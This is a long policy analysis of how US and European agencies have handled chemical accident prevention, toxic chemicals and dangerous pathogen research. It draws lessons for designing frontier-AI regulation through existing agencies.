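When a list of substances and weights triggers a duty, a company can tell whether the duty applies by checking its stock, and an inspector does not have to prove that a particular plant is dangerous. But such a list leaves out much of what determines the danger. At West, this included the wooden bins, the combustible material stored near the fertilizer, and a school about 550 feet away. An agency with other responsibilities also has to keep the list up to date, against opposition from the companies it would newly cover. And if the agency relies on companies to report themselves, it will miss those that have never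 heard of the list, even if the list is complete.

Lists of dangerous pathogens have some of the same weaknesses. A frontier-AI law triggered by a measure such as training compute would have them too, because a developer could reach a dangerous capability with less compute or by combining a model with other tools.

The 1990 law also has a general duty clause, which makes anyone who handles an extremely hazardous substance, listed or not, responsible for identifying the dangers and preventing releases. A 1989 Senate committee report indicates that this was meant to include substances that cause harm by blast or fire. EPA could therefore have used the clause at West before the explosion, and the Board believes it could probably have cited the company afterwards. EPA did neither. It does not claim that the clause is as easy to apply as a specific regulation, because an official has to show that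 both the substance and the company's handling of it are dangerous. A broad duty covers unexpected cases only if the agency has staff who look for them.

Older institutions in other countries did cover this fertilizer. In Britain, anyone who wants to store large amounts of it needs consent from the local planning authority, which must first consult the national safety and environment regulators. Like EPA, the planning authority is an existing body with an added duty, but it considers where the plant will be as well as what it will contain.

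### What changed after the explosion

OSHA issued 24 citations to the company, nine of them for serious violations of the 1971 standard on ammonium nitrate. Homeland Security did not cite it for the missing Top-Screen. In August 2013 President Obama ordered the agencies to coordinate better, and they published a joint advisory on storing ammonium nitrate that month. In December 2014 OSHA gave its inspectors nine pages of guidance on the 1971 standard. The Board welcomed the guidance but pointed out that it did not fund more inspections. It wanted OSHA to set a minimum number of visits each year in the regions with the most fertilizer plants.

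OSHA also tried to narrow the exemption for retailers. When it wrote the Process Safety Management standard, it intended the exemption for businesses that sell small packages, and gave a petrol station as an example. In later letters it exempted any plant that made more than half its income from sales to end users, which included West and, by the industry's count, more than 3,800 others that stored ammonia. OSHA withdrew those letters in a memorandum in July 2015. In September 2016 a federal appeals court threw out the memorandum because OSHA had skipped the public rulemaking needed to change a standard, even though OSHA had widened the exemption by letter.

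Texas also enacted a law in June 2015 that barred companies from keeping ammonium nitrate within 30 feet of combustible material and allowed the state fire marshal to inspect their storage sites. Its sponsor told a committee that the bill only put existing rules into statute. Texas still had no statewide fire code, and 79 per cent of its ammonium nitrate storage sites were in places that state law did not allow to adopt a fire code of their own.

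The Board made 19 recommendations, including that EPA add ammonium nitrate to its list and that OSHA either do the same or rewrite the 1971 standard. In January 2017, a year after the report, the Board's page on the *West Fertilizer Explosion and Fire* still showed all 19 as open.

### Did the programmes reduce accidents?

There is little evidence on whether these programmes reduce accidents. In *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (2026), a proposal to relax its programme, EPA argues that it lacks specific data showing that some of the current requirements have reduced accidents or would do so. A news summary from the Society of Environmental Journalists, *Chemical Accidents Rise as Trump Admin Proposes Weakening Safety Rules* (2026), reports that industrial releases that injured or killed people had risen by nearly 50 per cent in recent years. That rise does not show whether the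 programmes worked, because accidents might have risen even more without them. The requirements EPA lacks data on may also have had an effect that has not been measured.

Accident data are missing for the rule's newer requirements partly because companies have not yet had to follow some of them. The law firm Sidley's *Environmental, Health, and Safety Update* (2026) recounts that the government paused key provisions that EPA adopted in 2017 and that many never took effect. *RMP Rulemaking Redux*, a briefing from the law firm Beveridge & Diamond, says several duties from EPA's 2024 revision start in May 2027.

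Even good accident counts would be incomplete, because EPA's rules apply only to listed chemicals. A record built from companies' filings would leave out an explosion like the one at West, so the programme could look successful while the worst accidents involved substances it did not cover.

The West investigation offers some indirect evidence. The contrast between ammonia and ammonium nitrate suggests that companies give more attention to a chemical they store if it is listed, although this was one plant, and the company had other reasons to worry about ammonia. The Board found no sign that ammonium nitrate had ever detonated at an American site that complied with OSHA's 1971 standard. This suggests that compliance helps, but such explosions are rare and nobody knows how many sites complied. The Board thought the West disaster might have happened even if the bins had been treated.

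The difficulty of measuring these results, which is the central problem in the multitask model, also makes an agency's duties easy to attack when the agency is under pressure to cut costs. Savings to industry, by contrast, can be estimated in dollars. EPA estimates that its 2026 proposal would save industry about $235 million to $242 million a year.

### Three revisions and a fourth proposal

The basic duty in EPA's programme has lasted because Congress wrote it into the 1990 law. Any site with more than the threshold amount of a listed chemical must have a risk management plan, and no president can remove that requirement alone. EPA's additions have been far less stable, because EPA made them by regulation and can repeal them the same way.

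The first major revision grew out of President Obama's order after West. In January 2017, a week before he left office, EPA added requirements for independent audits, investigations into the root causes of accidents, closer coordination with local emergency services, more public information, and studies of whether companies could switch to safer technology. It did not extend the rules to ammonium nitrate. In December 2019, under President Trump, the agency rescinded most of the new prevention measures. In March 2024, under President Biden, it restored and extended many of them.

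In February 2026 EPA proposed to rescind or modify much of the 2024 revision. Most of the estimated savings, about $169 million a year, would come from companies no longer having to put safer technology in place. EPA also cites the instruction to coordinate with OSHA, arguing that its requirements should again match the Process Safety Management standard. EPA is thus using an instruction meant to prevent duplication as an argument against either agency going further than the other. In August 2026 the law firm Spencer Fane still expected a final rule later that year (*EPA Proposes Significant Revisions to Risk Management Program Regulations*, 2026).

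Companies, states and environmental groups have gone to court over each revision, and Sidley describes most of those cases as pending but dormant. A company deciding in 2026 whether to pay for safer equipment had good reason to wait, because the government had changed the rules in 2017, 2019 and 2024.

### The lapse of CFATS

Congress had given CFATS an expiry date and renewed the programme four times, but not a fifth, and its legal authority ended on 28 July 2023. Axios reported in *So long CFATS for now* (2023) that the House had voted 409 to 1 for a renewal, but Senator Rand Paul blocked quick passage of a two-year extension before the Senate left for the summer.

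The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which ran CFATS within Homeland Security, could then no longer require companies to report their chemicals, admit inspectors or carry out the security plans it had approved. About 100 inspectors switched to a separate voluntary programme, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chemical Industry Warns of Risks as Congress Lets Rule Lapse*. The mandatory programme had covered more than 3,000 plants. Four months later, Kelly Murray, the official in charge, wrote in *Resilience in a Time of Uncertainty* that the country had no regulatory programme for chemical security for the first time in 15 years.

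Trade associations for chemical makers and distributors supported bringing CFATS back, and 3E, a company that tracks chemical regulation, reported on an attempt to do this through an amendment to the annual defence bill. Mandatory oversight had still not returned when the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, reviewed chemical security. CISA told GAO that plants' inability to check workers for terrorist ties was a serious gap. GAO recommended voluntary ways to check them, but Homeland Security rejected the recommendation.

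In Mahoney and Thelen's theory, strong vetoes protect existing rules. An expiry date reverses this effect, because a programme that needs renewal can lapse if anyone is able to delay a vote. CFATS lapsed despite near-unanimous support in the House and the backing of the regulated companies, while EPA's basic duty has lasted since the 1990s even though many of the regulated companies would like it lightened. A legislature adding AI duties to an existing agency may want an expiry date because the technology changes so fast. A required review after a few years, with the duty continuing in the meantime, would allow the same reconsideration without the risk of a lapse.

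### Attempts to close the Safety Board

The Board's legal authority does not expire, but Congress must fund it every year. Sherwood (2026), in *Trump budget would eliminate agency investigating Longview chemical disaster*, reports that the president's proposal to end its funding from October 2026 was his sixth attempt since 2017. Congress had rejected the earlier ones. In January 2026, for example, it kept the Board at about $14 million for the rest of the fiscal year, according to NSPE, an engineers' professional society. For the following year, House Republicans proposed keeping the Board but cutting its budget by more than 40 per cent.

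The pressure has weakened the Board even though it has not closed. It should have five members, whom the president nominates and the Senate confirms, but President Trump left three seats empty. Only two members, both nominated by President Biden, were running it when a tank of caustic chemicals ruptured at a paper mill in Longview, Washington, on 26 May 2026 and killed 11 people. The Board sent a team, but its investigations usually take six to 18 months, and it had guaranteed funding for only four more months.

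The White House says the Board should close because its independence unconstitutionally limits the president's control of the executive branch and its work duplicates the powers of EPA and OSHA. Both agencies can investigate an accident, but each would then have to judge its own rules and inspections. At West, OSHA would have had to examine why its inspectors had not visited for 28 years, and EPA why it had left ammonium nitrate off its list.

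## Toxic chemicals: a weak American law amended, a European one replaced

The accident-prevention rules apply to plants that store large amounts of a dangerous chemical. A different law, the Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA) of 1976, governs whether companies may make and sell a chemical at all. Congress put EPA, then six years old, in charge of it. The Act was so weak that EPA rarely restricted a chemical already on the market, and Congress took 40 years to strengthen it. The European Union also started with weak rules, but it replaced them in 2006 and set up a new agency. Both histories bear on whether a government should accept a weak law in the hope of improving it later.

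### What EPA had to prove

About 62,000 chemicals were already in commerce when EPA began reviewing new ones in 1979, and the Act let companies keep making them without review. By 1994 the official inventory held about 72,000, according to GAO, so EPA had reviewed only the newest 10,000.

A company with a new chemical had to notify EPA at least 90 days before making it, but did not have to test it first. In 2005 GAO found that EPA's reviews of these notices gave limited assurance that it would spot the risks. Only about 15 per cent of the notices included health or safety test results, so EPA mostly had to guess a chemical's risks from the behaviour of similar molecules.

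EPA could require tests of a chemical already on sale only by writing a regulation. It first had to find that the chemical might present an unreasonable risk, or that large quantities were reaching people or the environment. Officials therefore often needed evidence that a chemical was dangerous before they could require the tests that would provide it. In three decades, EPA required tests on fewer than 200 of the original 62,000 chemicals. An AI law would have the same flaw if a regulator could examine a model only after showing that it was probably dangerous.

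Restricting a chemical was harder still. EPA had to show that the risk was unreasonable after weighing the costs, and then choose the "least burdensome" measure that gave adequate protection. It also had to support the decision with "substantial evidence", a stricter test than courts apply to most regulations.

### The asbestos ruling

Asbestos should have been an easy case, because doctors had known for decades that it caused cancer. After ten years of work, EPA issued a rule in 1989 that banned most products containing it, in stages. EPA estimated that the ban would save 202 lives, or 148 if future lives were discounted the way economists discount future money, and would cost $450 million to $800 million.

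In *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA* (1991), the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, struck down most of the ban. It objected mainly that EPA had compared a ban only with doing nothing. The court read "least burdensome" as requiring EPA to start with the mildest option, such as a warning label, and show that it would not be enough before considering the next. The judges also objected to spending $200 million to $300 million on banning asbestos pipes, shingles and roof coatings to save about seven lives.

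Brakes and other friction products accounted for 102 of the 148 lives, and the court thought EPA had made its best case there. But EPA had not properly studied whether cars with other brakes would crash more often. The court let EPA ban products that were no longer made. It later clarified the status of the first stage of the ban, which covered products such as roofing felt and floor tiles (Environmental Law Reporter, 1992).

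EPA could have done the missing safety study and written a narrower rule for brakes, but it did not. The ruling led the agency to give low priority to its power over existing chemicals, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins' review, *Toxic Substances Control Act in Transition*. GAO's *Chemical Regulation* counted only five existing chemicals that EPA had regulated as unreasonable risks since 1976. EPA issued all five rules before the ruling and no more in the 25 years after it. Rothschild (2024), in the *Harvard Environmental Law Review*, writes that people long considered the Act a dead letter.

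The court's demands partly explain this, but EPA also did little to build cases that might have met them. In a 2013 report, GAO calculated that EPA would need at least ten more years to assess the 83 chemicals it had prioritized.

### Why the industry wanted a federal law

Starting in 2005, Senator Frank Lautenberg, a New Jersey Democrat, introduced bills that would have made companies show their chemicals were safe. None passed. In May 2013 he joined David Vitter, a Louisiana Republican, on a more modest bill. Lautenberg died two weeks later, and Tom Udall, a New Mexico Democrat, continued the negotiations.

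By then states were acting on their own. California restricted phthalates, a group of plastic softeners, in toys in 2007. Maine and Washington passed laws on chemicals in children's products in 2008, and about a dozen states restricted bisphenol A in baby bottles. A company selling nationwide faced a growing number of different bans and reporting lists. The 1976 Act overrode state restrictions only where EPA had acted, and EPA seldom had. Many American companies were already producing safety data for Europe.

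The American Chemistry Council, the industry's main trade association, backed a compromise that would strengthen EPA and limit the states. The Environmental Defense Fund also supported it, but other environmental groups objected to the limits on states. In 2016 the House passed the final bill 403 to 12, and the Senate passed it by voice vote.

| Subject | 1976 Act | After the 2016 amendments |
|---|---|---|
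| Chemicals already on sale | EPA may review them | EPA must set priorities, keep at least 20 evaluations under way and finish each within three and a half years |
| Judging the risk | EPA weighs risk against cost | EPA ignores cost at this stage |
| Choosing a restriction | The least burdensome that protects adequately | Whatever removes the unreasonable risk, with costs considered when EPA compares options |
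| Tests | EPA must write a regulation | EPA can issue an order, including to get data for an evaluation |
| New chemicals | The company can start after the review period if EPA does nothing | EPA must first make a finding on the risk |
| Certain persistent toxic chemicals | No special rule | EPA must reduce exposure as far as practicable, without a full evaluation |
| Trade secrets | Claims last indefinitely | Companies must justify most claims and renew them after ten years |
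| State laws | EPA restrictions override many state ones | States must also hold off on new restrictions during most evaluations |
| Fees | At most $2,500 for a new-chemical notice | Companies pay part of the cost of reviews, under a power lasting ten years |

The amendments kept the term "unreasonable risk", the substantial-evidence test and EPA's duty to prove its case, but they gave EPA deadlines that auditors can track and courts can enforce. In the multitask model, such deadlines raise the reward for work that an agency could previously neglect unnoticed.

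The limit on states has a safeguard against federal delay. A state must wait only until EPA finishes its evaluation or the deadline for finishing it passes, whichever comes first.

### Evaluations and deadlines since 2016

EPA defined the scope of its first ten evaluations on time. GAO's *EPA Chemical Reviews* (2023) reports that the agency missed all but one of the later deadlines, partly because of poor workforce planning. It finished all ten evaluations by January 2021, though it left some uses of asbestos for a second round.

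In December 2019 EPA began evaluating 20 more chemicals. The law gave it until mid-2023 at the latest, but it finished the first evaluation only in September 2024. In May 2026, according to Arnold & Porter's *The Chemical Compound* (2026), it completed one on 1,2-dichloroethane, which manufacturers use to make vinyl chloride, and found an unreasonable risk in 15 uses. Two others from the same group were still drafts in October 2026, almost seven years after EPA started (Bergeson 2026, *EPA Releases Draft Risk Evaluations for trans-1,2-Dichloroethylene and 1,2-Dichloropropane*).

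Reviews of new chemicals have also been slow. The law requires EPA to make a finding on each one before it can be manufactured, and GAO's *New Chemicals Program* (January 2025) concluded that the agency still needed a systematic way to manage and assess the programme's performance.

Even so, by the end of 2024 EPA had issued final restrictions on five of the first ten chemicals, so the amendments had a practical effect. Several of those restrictions have since faced setbacks.

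### Two rules in the same court

In March 2024 EPA banned the remaining uses of chrysotile, the only kind of asbestos that American companies still imported. The rule covers replacement brakes, gaskets and the diaphragms that some plants use to make chlorine, and its phase-outs last from months to years. It does not cover asbestos already in buildings. The Trump administration considered reopening the rule in 2025 but dropped the idea that July (Gelman 2026, *No Standing, Asbestos Ban Stands*).

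Chemical companies argued that the ban went too far, while unions and health groups argued that it did not go far enough. Industry argued, among other things, that EPA should have referred workplace asbestos to OSHA, according to the blog Workers' Compensation (2025). According to the Asbestos Disease Awareness Organization (2026), one of the challengers, the government's lawyer told the Fifth Circuit that if EPA could not ban asbestos, it was unclear when it could ban anything.

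On 19 November 2026 the court dismissed every challenge because none of the groups had properly shown that the rule harmed its members. Gelman calls the rule the first asbestos ban under the Act to survive an appeal. But in its opinion, *Texas Chemistry Council v. United States Environmental Protection Agency* (Engelhardt, 2026), the court did not consider whether the ban was lawful, so the ban survived without any court finding that EPA had met the amended law's requirements.

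Two months earlier another panel of the same court had considered the merits of a similar rule and thrown it out. The rule covered methylene chloride, a solvent in paint strippers and degreasers. EPA had identified 53 uses, banned 40 and put strict exposure limits on the other 13. The court found legal errors and a lack of substantial evidence (quoted in Bergeson 2026, *Appellate Court Grants Industry Petitioners' Petition for Review*).

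The court found three problems with EPA's methylene chloride rule, according to *Methylene Chloride Ruling Limits EPA Rule* (Jones, 2026). EPA had judged the chemical as a whole when it should have judged each use separately. It had assumed, without support, that workers wore no protective equipment. It also hadn't adequately explained why workers needed an eight-hour limit of 2 parts per million when OSHA's limit was 25.

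The new administration had also weakened the defence. In May 2025 EPA told the court that it would no longer defend two of its positions, according to Bloomberg Law's *EPA Reverses Stance in Defense of Ban on Most Uses of Solvent* (2025).

The substantial-evidence test contributed to both the 1991 and the 2026 defeats. Congress had removed the "least burdensome" clause, but Bergeson (2026), in *The East Fork Decision*, expects the new ruling to have far-reaching effects on EPA's other work under the Act. Courts can also apply the test against lenient decisions. In July 2026 the Ninth Circuit held in *Alaska Community Action on Tox v. USEPA* (2026) that EPA lacked substantial evidence for its decision not to further restrict decaBDE, a persistent flame retardant, in recycled goods and waste.

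EPA's easier route to test data, its 2016 power to order tests, has also had a setback. In 2024 a court cancelled an order to test a solvent because EPA had relied on information it had not made public. This was the first ruling on the power, according to Bloomberg Law's *Industry Wins First Case Fighting EPA's Chemical Test Authority* (2024). EPA keeps the power and can issue such an order again with a better explanation, but doing so takes time.

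### The law reopened in 2026

Congress had authorized the fees only until 30 September 2026. *Proposed TSCA Amendments* (2026) describes drafts that both chambers published early that year to renew the fees and revise the Act. Bloomberg Government's *Lawmakers, Witness Clash Over Draft Bill Revising Chemicals Law* (2026) reports that the House draft would change the criteria for regulating a chemical, and that Republicans and Democrats disagreed over whether this would help or harm public health. Unlike CFATS, the Act itself had no expiry date, but the need to renew the fees gave opponents of the 2016 duties a chance to seek changes to them.

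EPA has also proposed new rules for evaluating chemicals and asked for comments on loosening or otherwise changing its restrictions on two more solvents, according to Bloomberg Government's *EPA's Paused Chemical Lawsuits Offer Path to Regulatory Overhaul*. Lawsuits over the existing rules and restrictions are on hold in the meantime.

### Europe starts again

Europe's earlier rules had much the same weakness as the American Act. They treated about 100,000 chemicals on the market before September 1981 as existing substances, which companies could keep selling without new tests. Public authorities had to assess the risks. From 1993 they chose 141 substances as priorities, but progress was slow. In 2001 the European Commission proposed replacing the rules.

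The result was REACH, a 2006 regulation on the registration, evaluation, authorisation and restriction of chemicals. It replaced about 40 earlier legal instruments and created the European Chemicals Agency (ECHA) in Helsinki. Any company that makes or imports at least a tonne of a substance a year must normally register it with safety data, and may not sell it otherwise. The requirements increase with the amount. GAO compared the two systems in 2007 and concluded that REACH made companies ensure that their chemicals did no harm, whereas the American Act generally made EPA prove that chemicals would do harm.

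REACH controls dangerous substances in two main ways. Authorisation bans the use of a listed substance after a set date unless the Commission permits a particular use. Restriction allows the EU to limit or ban a use directly. ECHA, the new agency, gives scientific advice through its committees, but it still depends on older institutions for most of its effect, because the Commission and member states make the decisions and national authorities enforce them.

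Companies registered the highest-volume chemicals by 2010 and the lowest-volume ones by 2018, and ECHA ended up with files on more than 21,000 substances. In 2018 ECHA found important safety information missing in about three-quarters of the files it checked in depth. It tended to choose files with suspected gaps, so the figure overstates the problem across all files, but companies had been able to register and sell chemicals without complete data. The law at first required ECHA to check only 5 per cent of files, and the EU raised this to 20 per cent in 2020.

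Decisions have also been slow. The Commission has three months to draft a decision on an application for authorisation. In 2024 the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU bodies, found that the Commission took more than 14 months on average. Companies could usually keep using the substance while they waited. The Commission also promised in 2020 to propose a revision of REACH by 2022, but missed that date.

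Asbestos is a poor test of REACH, because the EU decided in 1999, under a directive that REACH later replaced, to ban nearly all remaining uses from 2005. Europe's old law could produce a ban that America's could not, even though both were weak at getting data on thousands of less notorious chemicals.

### Whether the weak law delayed a stronger one

The 1976 Act did some good that would not have happened if the bill had failed. It banned most manufacture of PCBs, a group of toxic industrial oils, by name, so EPA did not have to prove the case for a ban. It also gave EPA an inventory of chemicals and a staff to review new ones, and the 2016 amendments built on both. Nobody can know whether Congress would have passed a stronger law in the 1980s if it had passed nothing in 1976.

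After 1991, though, the Act protected companies more than it threatened them. Chemical makers only had to keep Congress from revising it, as in Hacker's account of drift. The Act's public failure in court was not enough to bring about a revision. The industry changed its position when states began to regulate, which the Act allowed them to do wherever EPA had not acted. If Congress had barred state laws in 1976 while giving EPA the same weak powers, much of the pressure for reform would have disappeared.

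Europe's first law was also weak, but the EU replaced it five years after the Commission's proposal, so weakness alone does not determine how long a law lasts. Replacing the law let the EU change who had to produce the data, which the American amendments largely did not do. Registering everything took until 2018, however, and companies submitted incomplete files. A country with no frontier-AI regulator could apply the same rule through an existing agency from the start, by requiring developers to submit test results before they release a model. The agency would still need enough staff to check the results.

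## Dangerous pathogen research: oversight added to the agencies that fund it

The US government pays for much of the dangerous pathogen research it oversees and does some of it in its own laboratories. EPA, by contrast, does not pay the chemical companies it regulates to make chemicals. Scientists alter viruses and bacteria to learn how they cause disease and how an epidemic might start. But an altered pathogen could escape in an accident, or someone could steal it or misuse the published results.

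The United States has added two kinds of oversight to its health and agriculture agencies. The first, the Federal Select Agent Program, is statutory and binds every laboratory that keeps a listed pathogen, whoever funds the work. The second is a set of conditions on federal research grants, which can cover unlisted pathogens but bind only institutions that want federal money. The White House has rewritten these conditions several times, most recently in July 2026.

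### Registration and inspection

Security Management's *Containment Strategies* (2018) traces the Select Agent Program to security concerns after bioterrorism attacks in the 1990s and later. Congress built the program in stages, starting with a 1996 law that made the Department of Health and Human Services regulate shipments of dangerous pathogens between laboratories. In 2001 Congress barred some groups, including convicted felons, from having the pathogens. A 2002 law required laboratories that keep or use the pathogens to register, and made the Department of Agriculture responsible for pathogens that threaten crops and livestock.

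The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), part of the health department, runs the programme jointly with the Department of Agriculture. A laboratory must tell them which listed agents it will hold and what it will do with them. It must also write safety and security plans and admit inspectors. Staff who handle the agents need a background check. Ebola and the influenza strain behind the 1918 pandemic are on the list. In October 2017 the programme oversaw 276 laboratories, according to The Scientist's *Security Lapses in Handling of Deadly Pathogens*.

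The programme has enforcement powers. In 2007 CDC halted all work with listed agents at Texas A&M University, which had failed to report that a worker had been infected with one in the laboratory. The university paid a $1 million fine the next year. In 2019 CDC stopped such work at the Army's main biodefence laboratory, at Fort Detrick in Maryland, because of problems decontaminating waste water. Conditions on health department grants would have given CDC little power over an Army laboratory.

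But inspectors have also missed serious errors. GAO told Congress in 2017 that a Defense Department laboratory had accidentally sent live anthrax bacteria to nearly 200 other laboratories over 12 years. In 2014 government scientists found decades-old vials of smallpox in a Food and Drug Administration storage room. GAO's *High-Containment Laboratories* (2016) concluded that nobody knew how many times laboratories had tried and failed to make a pathogen harmless between 2003 and 2015.

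CDC and the Department of Agriculture, which run the programme, both have laboratories of their own. GAO's *High-Containment Laboratories* (2017) warned that the programme let some agencies oversee their own laboratories, which could create a conflict of interest. An inspector who closes a laboratory at their own agency stops a colleague's research and embarrasses their employer. CDC and the Department of Agriculture can reduce the conflict by inspecting each other's laboratories, which is possible only because Congress put two agencies in charge of the programme. GAO made 11 recommendations and later reported that CDC had carried out the ones addressed to it.

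### The virus CDC left off the list

The COVID-19 pandemic showed that the list's requirements can also hinder an emergency response. GAO's *Public Health Preparedness* (2023) reports that CDC never added SARS-CoV-2 to the list during the emergency because testing laboratories would have had to report every infected sample, and much of the work on treatments would have been restricted to registered laboratories with vetted staff. CDC can exempt people responding to an emergency, but the statute limits each exemption to 60 days, and the pandemic lasted more than two years.

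In November 2021, CDC began regulating certain laboratory-made hybrids of SARS-CoV-2 and the earlier SARS virus, because doing so would not interfere with the pandemic response. It acted after an official at a research institution volunteered that scientists there planned work that might enhance SARS-CoV-2. Hybrids of two SARS-CoV-2 strains remained unregulated, and in 2022 researchers at Boston University reported making one.

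Only Congress can lengthen the 60-day period, so CDC cannot fix a rule that works badly in a long emergency. Britain and Canada avoid part of the problem by not relying on a list. GAO pointed out in 2017 testimony that both countries regulate all potentially hazardous pathogens.

### Rules written into grants

A funding agency can attach conditions to a research grant, much like terms in a contract, and stop paying if the university breaks them. The White House can introduce such conditions without a new law from Congress, and few large universities can afford to turn down federal money.

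The government used this method in 2012 and 2014 for "dual-use research of concern", legitimate research whose results someone could directly misuse to cause serious harm. The policies covered 15 pathogens and toxins, all already select agents, and seven kinds of experiment, such as those that might make an agent more harmful. Researchers had to identify such work, their institution had to assess it and write a plan to reduce the risks, and the funding agency had to approve the plan. An institution that took federal life-science money had to apply the policy to all its research on the 15 agents, even if a private donor was paying.

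By then scientists were arguing about a narrower kind of work, gain-of-function research, which gives a pathogen a new or stronger trait. Two studies published in 2012 had produced bird flu viruses that could spread through the air between ferrets, which researchers often use to study human respiratory disease. In autumn 2014, after several accidents in government laboratories, the government paused funding for experiments expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more transmissible or more harmful. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the health department's main research funder, identified 21 affected projects.

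In 2017 the health department introduced a framework for deciding which of these experiments to fund. It covered "enhanced potential pandemic pathogens", meaning pathogens that scientists had made more transmissible or more virulent and that were likely to spread uncontrollably and cause severe disease. GAO describes the review as "layered onto" the ordinary grant process. An agency that wanted to fund a proposal had to refer it to a group of experts in the department if the agency could reasonably anticipate that the work would involve such a pathogen. The group weighed the risks and benefits and made a recommendation, which the agency could reject.

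### Three referrals in five years

By September 2022 the department had reviewed three proposals, all on influenza and all from NIH's National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases. Two were for projects that the 2014 pause had interrupted, and NIH funded both on the terms the group recommended. The group would have allowed the third with extra precautions, but NIH funded it only after the researchers switched to methods that did not involve an enhanced pathogen.

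The low number may mean that very little research met the definition, which excluded vaccine production and the monitoring of natural viruses. It may also mean that agencies failed to refer projects they should have. The 21 projects paused in 2014 do not show why the number was low, because the pause used a broader test. GAO could not determine the reason either. The framework set no standard for "reasonably anticipated", and one expert told GAO that the phrase could mean either more likely than not or certain. NIH officials called the criteria clear, yet the infectious-disease institute had written its own guidance telling staff to refer doubtful cases.

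GAO also criticised the department for keeping the reviewers' qualifications secret and not explaining how the reviewers applied their criteria. Officials replied that staff had received threats over their supposed involvement in gain-of-function research, and that openness about proposals could expose researchers' intellectual property. GAO accepted that some secrecy was necessary but thought the department could describe the reviewers' expertise without naming them. The department neither agreed nor disagreed with GAO's two recommendations on these points, and had not carried out either by December 2025, according to GAO's *High Risk Research* (2026).

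For the two funded projects, the institute added the reporting requirements the reviewers had requested, so the department's review made some difference to the proposals it received. The review's weakness was that it depended on the funders to send it proposals.

### When the funder is the judge

Critics see this dependence as a structural fault. As the multitask model would predict, a research institute that earns its reputation and budget from discoveries has little to gain from sending a promising project for a review that may delay or stop it. NIH had set up committees to decide on referrals, so GAO did not list a lack of independence among the framework's failings, although the committees were inside NIH.

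One NIH grant shows how much rested on the funder's judgement. It paid the EcoHealth Alliance, a research non-profit, to study bat coronaviruses. NIH decided that the framework did not apply, because nobody had shown that these newly found viruses could infect people and it did not expect the planned experiments to make them more dangerous to humans. When a progress report later described laboratory-made hybrids, NIH staff noticed the risk and told the researchers to stop that work if the hybrids grew faster than a set limit. Funders can fairly say that noticing the risk took people who understood the science and were already reading the reports. But leaving the judgement to NIH also meant that no one outside the agency had weighed the risk beforehand.

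Oversight tied to federal funding can miss privately funded research. The 2017 framework applied only to proposals for health department money, and the dual-use policies applied only to institutions with some federal life-science funding. A company with neither kind of funding needed federal permission only if it worked with a select agent. White House officials told GAO they had aimed the policy at federal grants because they believed federal money supported most of this research, but they could not say how much of it was privately funded.

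In 2009 GAO recommended that a single body regularly assess the country's high-containment laboratories, including private ones. The White House disagreed, and the recommendation was still open at the end of 2025.

How much these gaps matter depends partly on the value of the research, which experts dispute. GAO interviewed eight of them for its 2026 report. Seven said the riskiest gain-of-function work had advanced knowledge of pathogens, and seven said it can pose safety and security risks. The eight split evenly on whether it had helped produce vaccines or treatments for particular viruses. Eight hand-picked experts cannot represent the field, but their disagreement shows why a reviewer's background could affect the verdict on a proposal.

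### From the 2024 policy to a ban

In early 2023 the government's biosecurity advisers said the 2017 definition was too narrow. The Washington Examiner's *Advisers call for greater NIH oversight of pathogens including coronavirus* reports that they wanted it to cover pathogens that are only moderately transmissible. In May 2024 the White House published a policy that merged the dual-use rules and the pandemic-pathogen review into one system with two categories of research. Under the U.S. Government's *US DURC PEPP Implementation Guidance*, only the second category went to department-level reviewers.

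The 2024 policy was to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Trump signed an executive order that told officials to replace it and to suspend funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" in the meantime. NIH's director, Jay Bhattacharya, argued at the signing that such research does not protect anyone from pandemics and might cause one. In June, NIH said it would end support for such projects in countries of concern or with inadequate oversight and suspend the rest, according to the University of Maine's *Research Compliance* page. Officials missed the deadline for the new policy, and in September Reason (2025) reported signs that NIH was still funding risky work on viruses.

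The replacement, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (20 July 2026), bans federal funding for research that has a substantial risk of producing any of seven results, such as a more transmissible pathogen or a re-created extinct one, if the result could seriously harm society. The rule applies to any biological agent, so no one has to keep a list up to date. The agency can fund an experiment that only might produce such a result after a review by a single new body that serves the whole government.

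Several provisions address the weaknesses GAO found. Researchers must state in writing whether their proposal falls under the policy, and the review body can audit up to a quarter of the proposals that researchers say are not covered. The body must name its members and confirm that they have no conflicts of interest. Under the policy, research "has the potential" for a dangerous result if experts would expect one with a "non-trivial likelihood". That is still vague, but it rules out results that are possible only in theory.

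However, the funding agencies set up the review body and make the final decision after receiving its recommendation. The change does more to address missed referrals than to change who decides.

An institution that breaks the rules can lose its current funding and up to five years of future life-science grants. Institutions with federal life-science funding must also report any dangerous privately funded research each year. Those without federal money are only strongly encouraged to follow equivalent procedures, and warned that refusing may count against them if they apply for it later. According to a footnote, stopping all such research would require a statute.

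The ban does not cover purely computational work in the United States, so a scientist can use software to design a new pathogen as long as the proposal does not include plans to make it. The White House will convene a group of agencies to monitor how AI is changing biology, according to Nextgov's *White House's new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026).

### The cost to ordinary research

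Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long called for stricter controls, said the policy could prove too loose or too strict, depending on how officials apply it. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins University, said it was meant to discourage infectious-disease research in general. A Chinese account, 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), quotes both and reports that 40 projects stopped in 2025 were still on hold, about half of them on tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. Other specialists warned in Infection Control Today's *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* (2026) that the limits could leave the country less ready for an outbreak.

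The tuberculosis projects are the best evidence for this complaint. A test based on possible consequences leaves many more scientists unsure whether their work is exempt than a list would, and a university lawyer is likely to advise caution when five years of funding are at stake.

The policy also delays research. The review body has about 90 days for each proposal, or 30 in urgent cases, but reviews can't start until the agencies create the body, which was due by mid-October 2026, and issue detailed guidance, due by mid-November. Flagged projects stay paused until both steps are complete, according to NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026). Some of the scientists on those projects had by then been waiting more than a year.

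The main rules now stand as follows.

| Rule | Basis | Whom it binds | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Select Agent Program | Statute | Any laboratory with a listed agent | In force |
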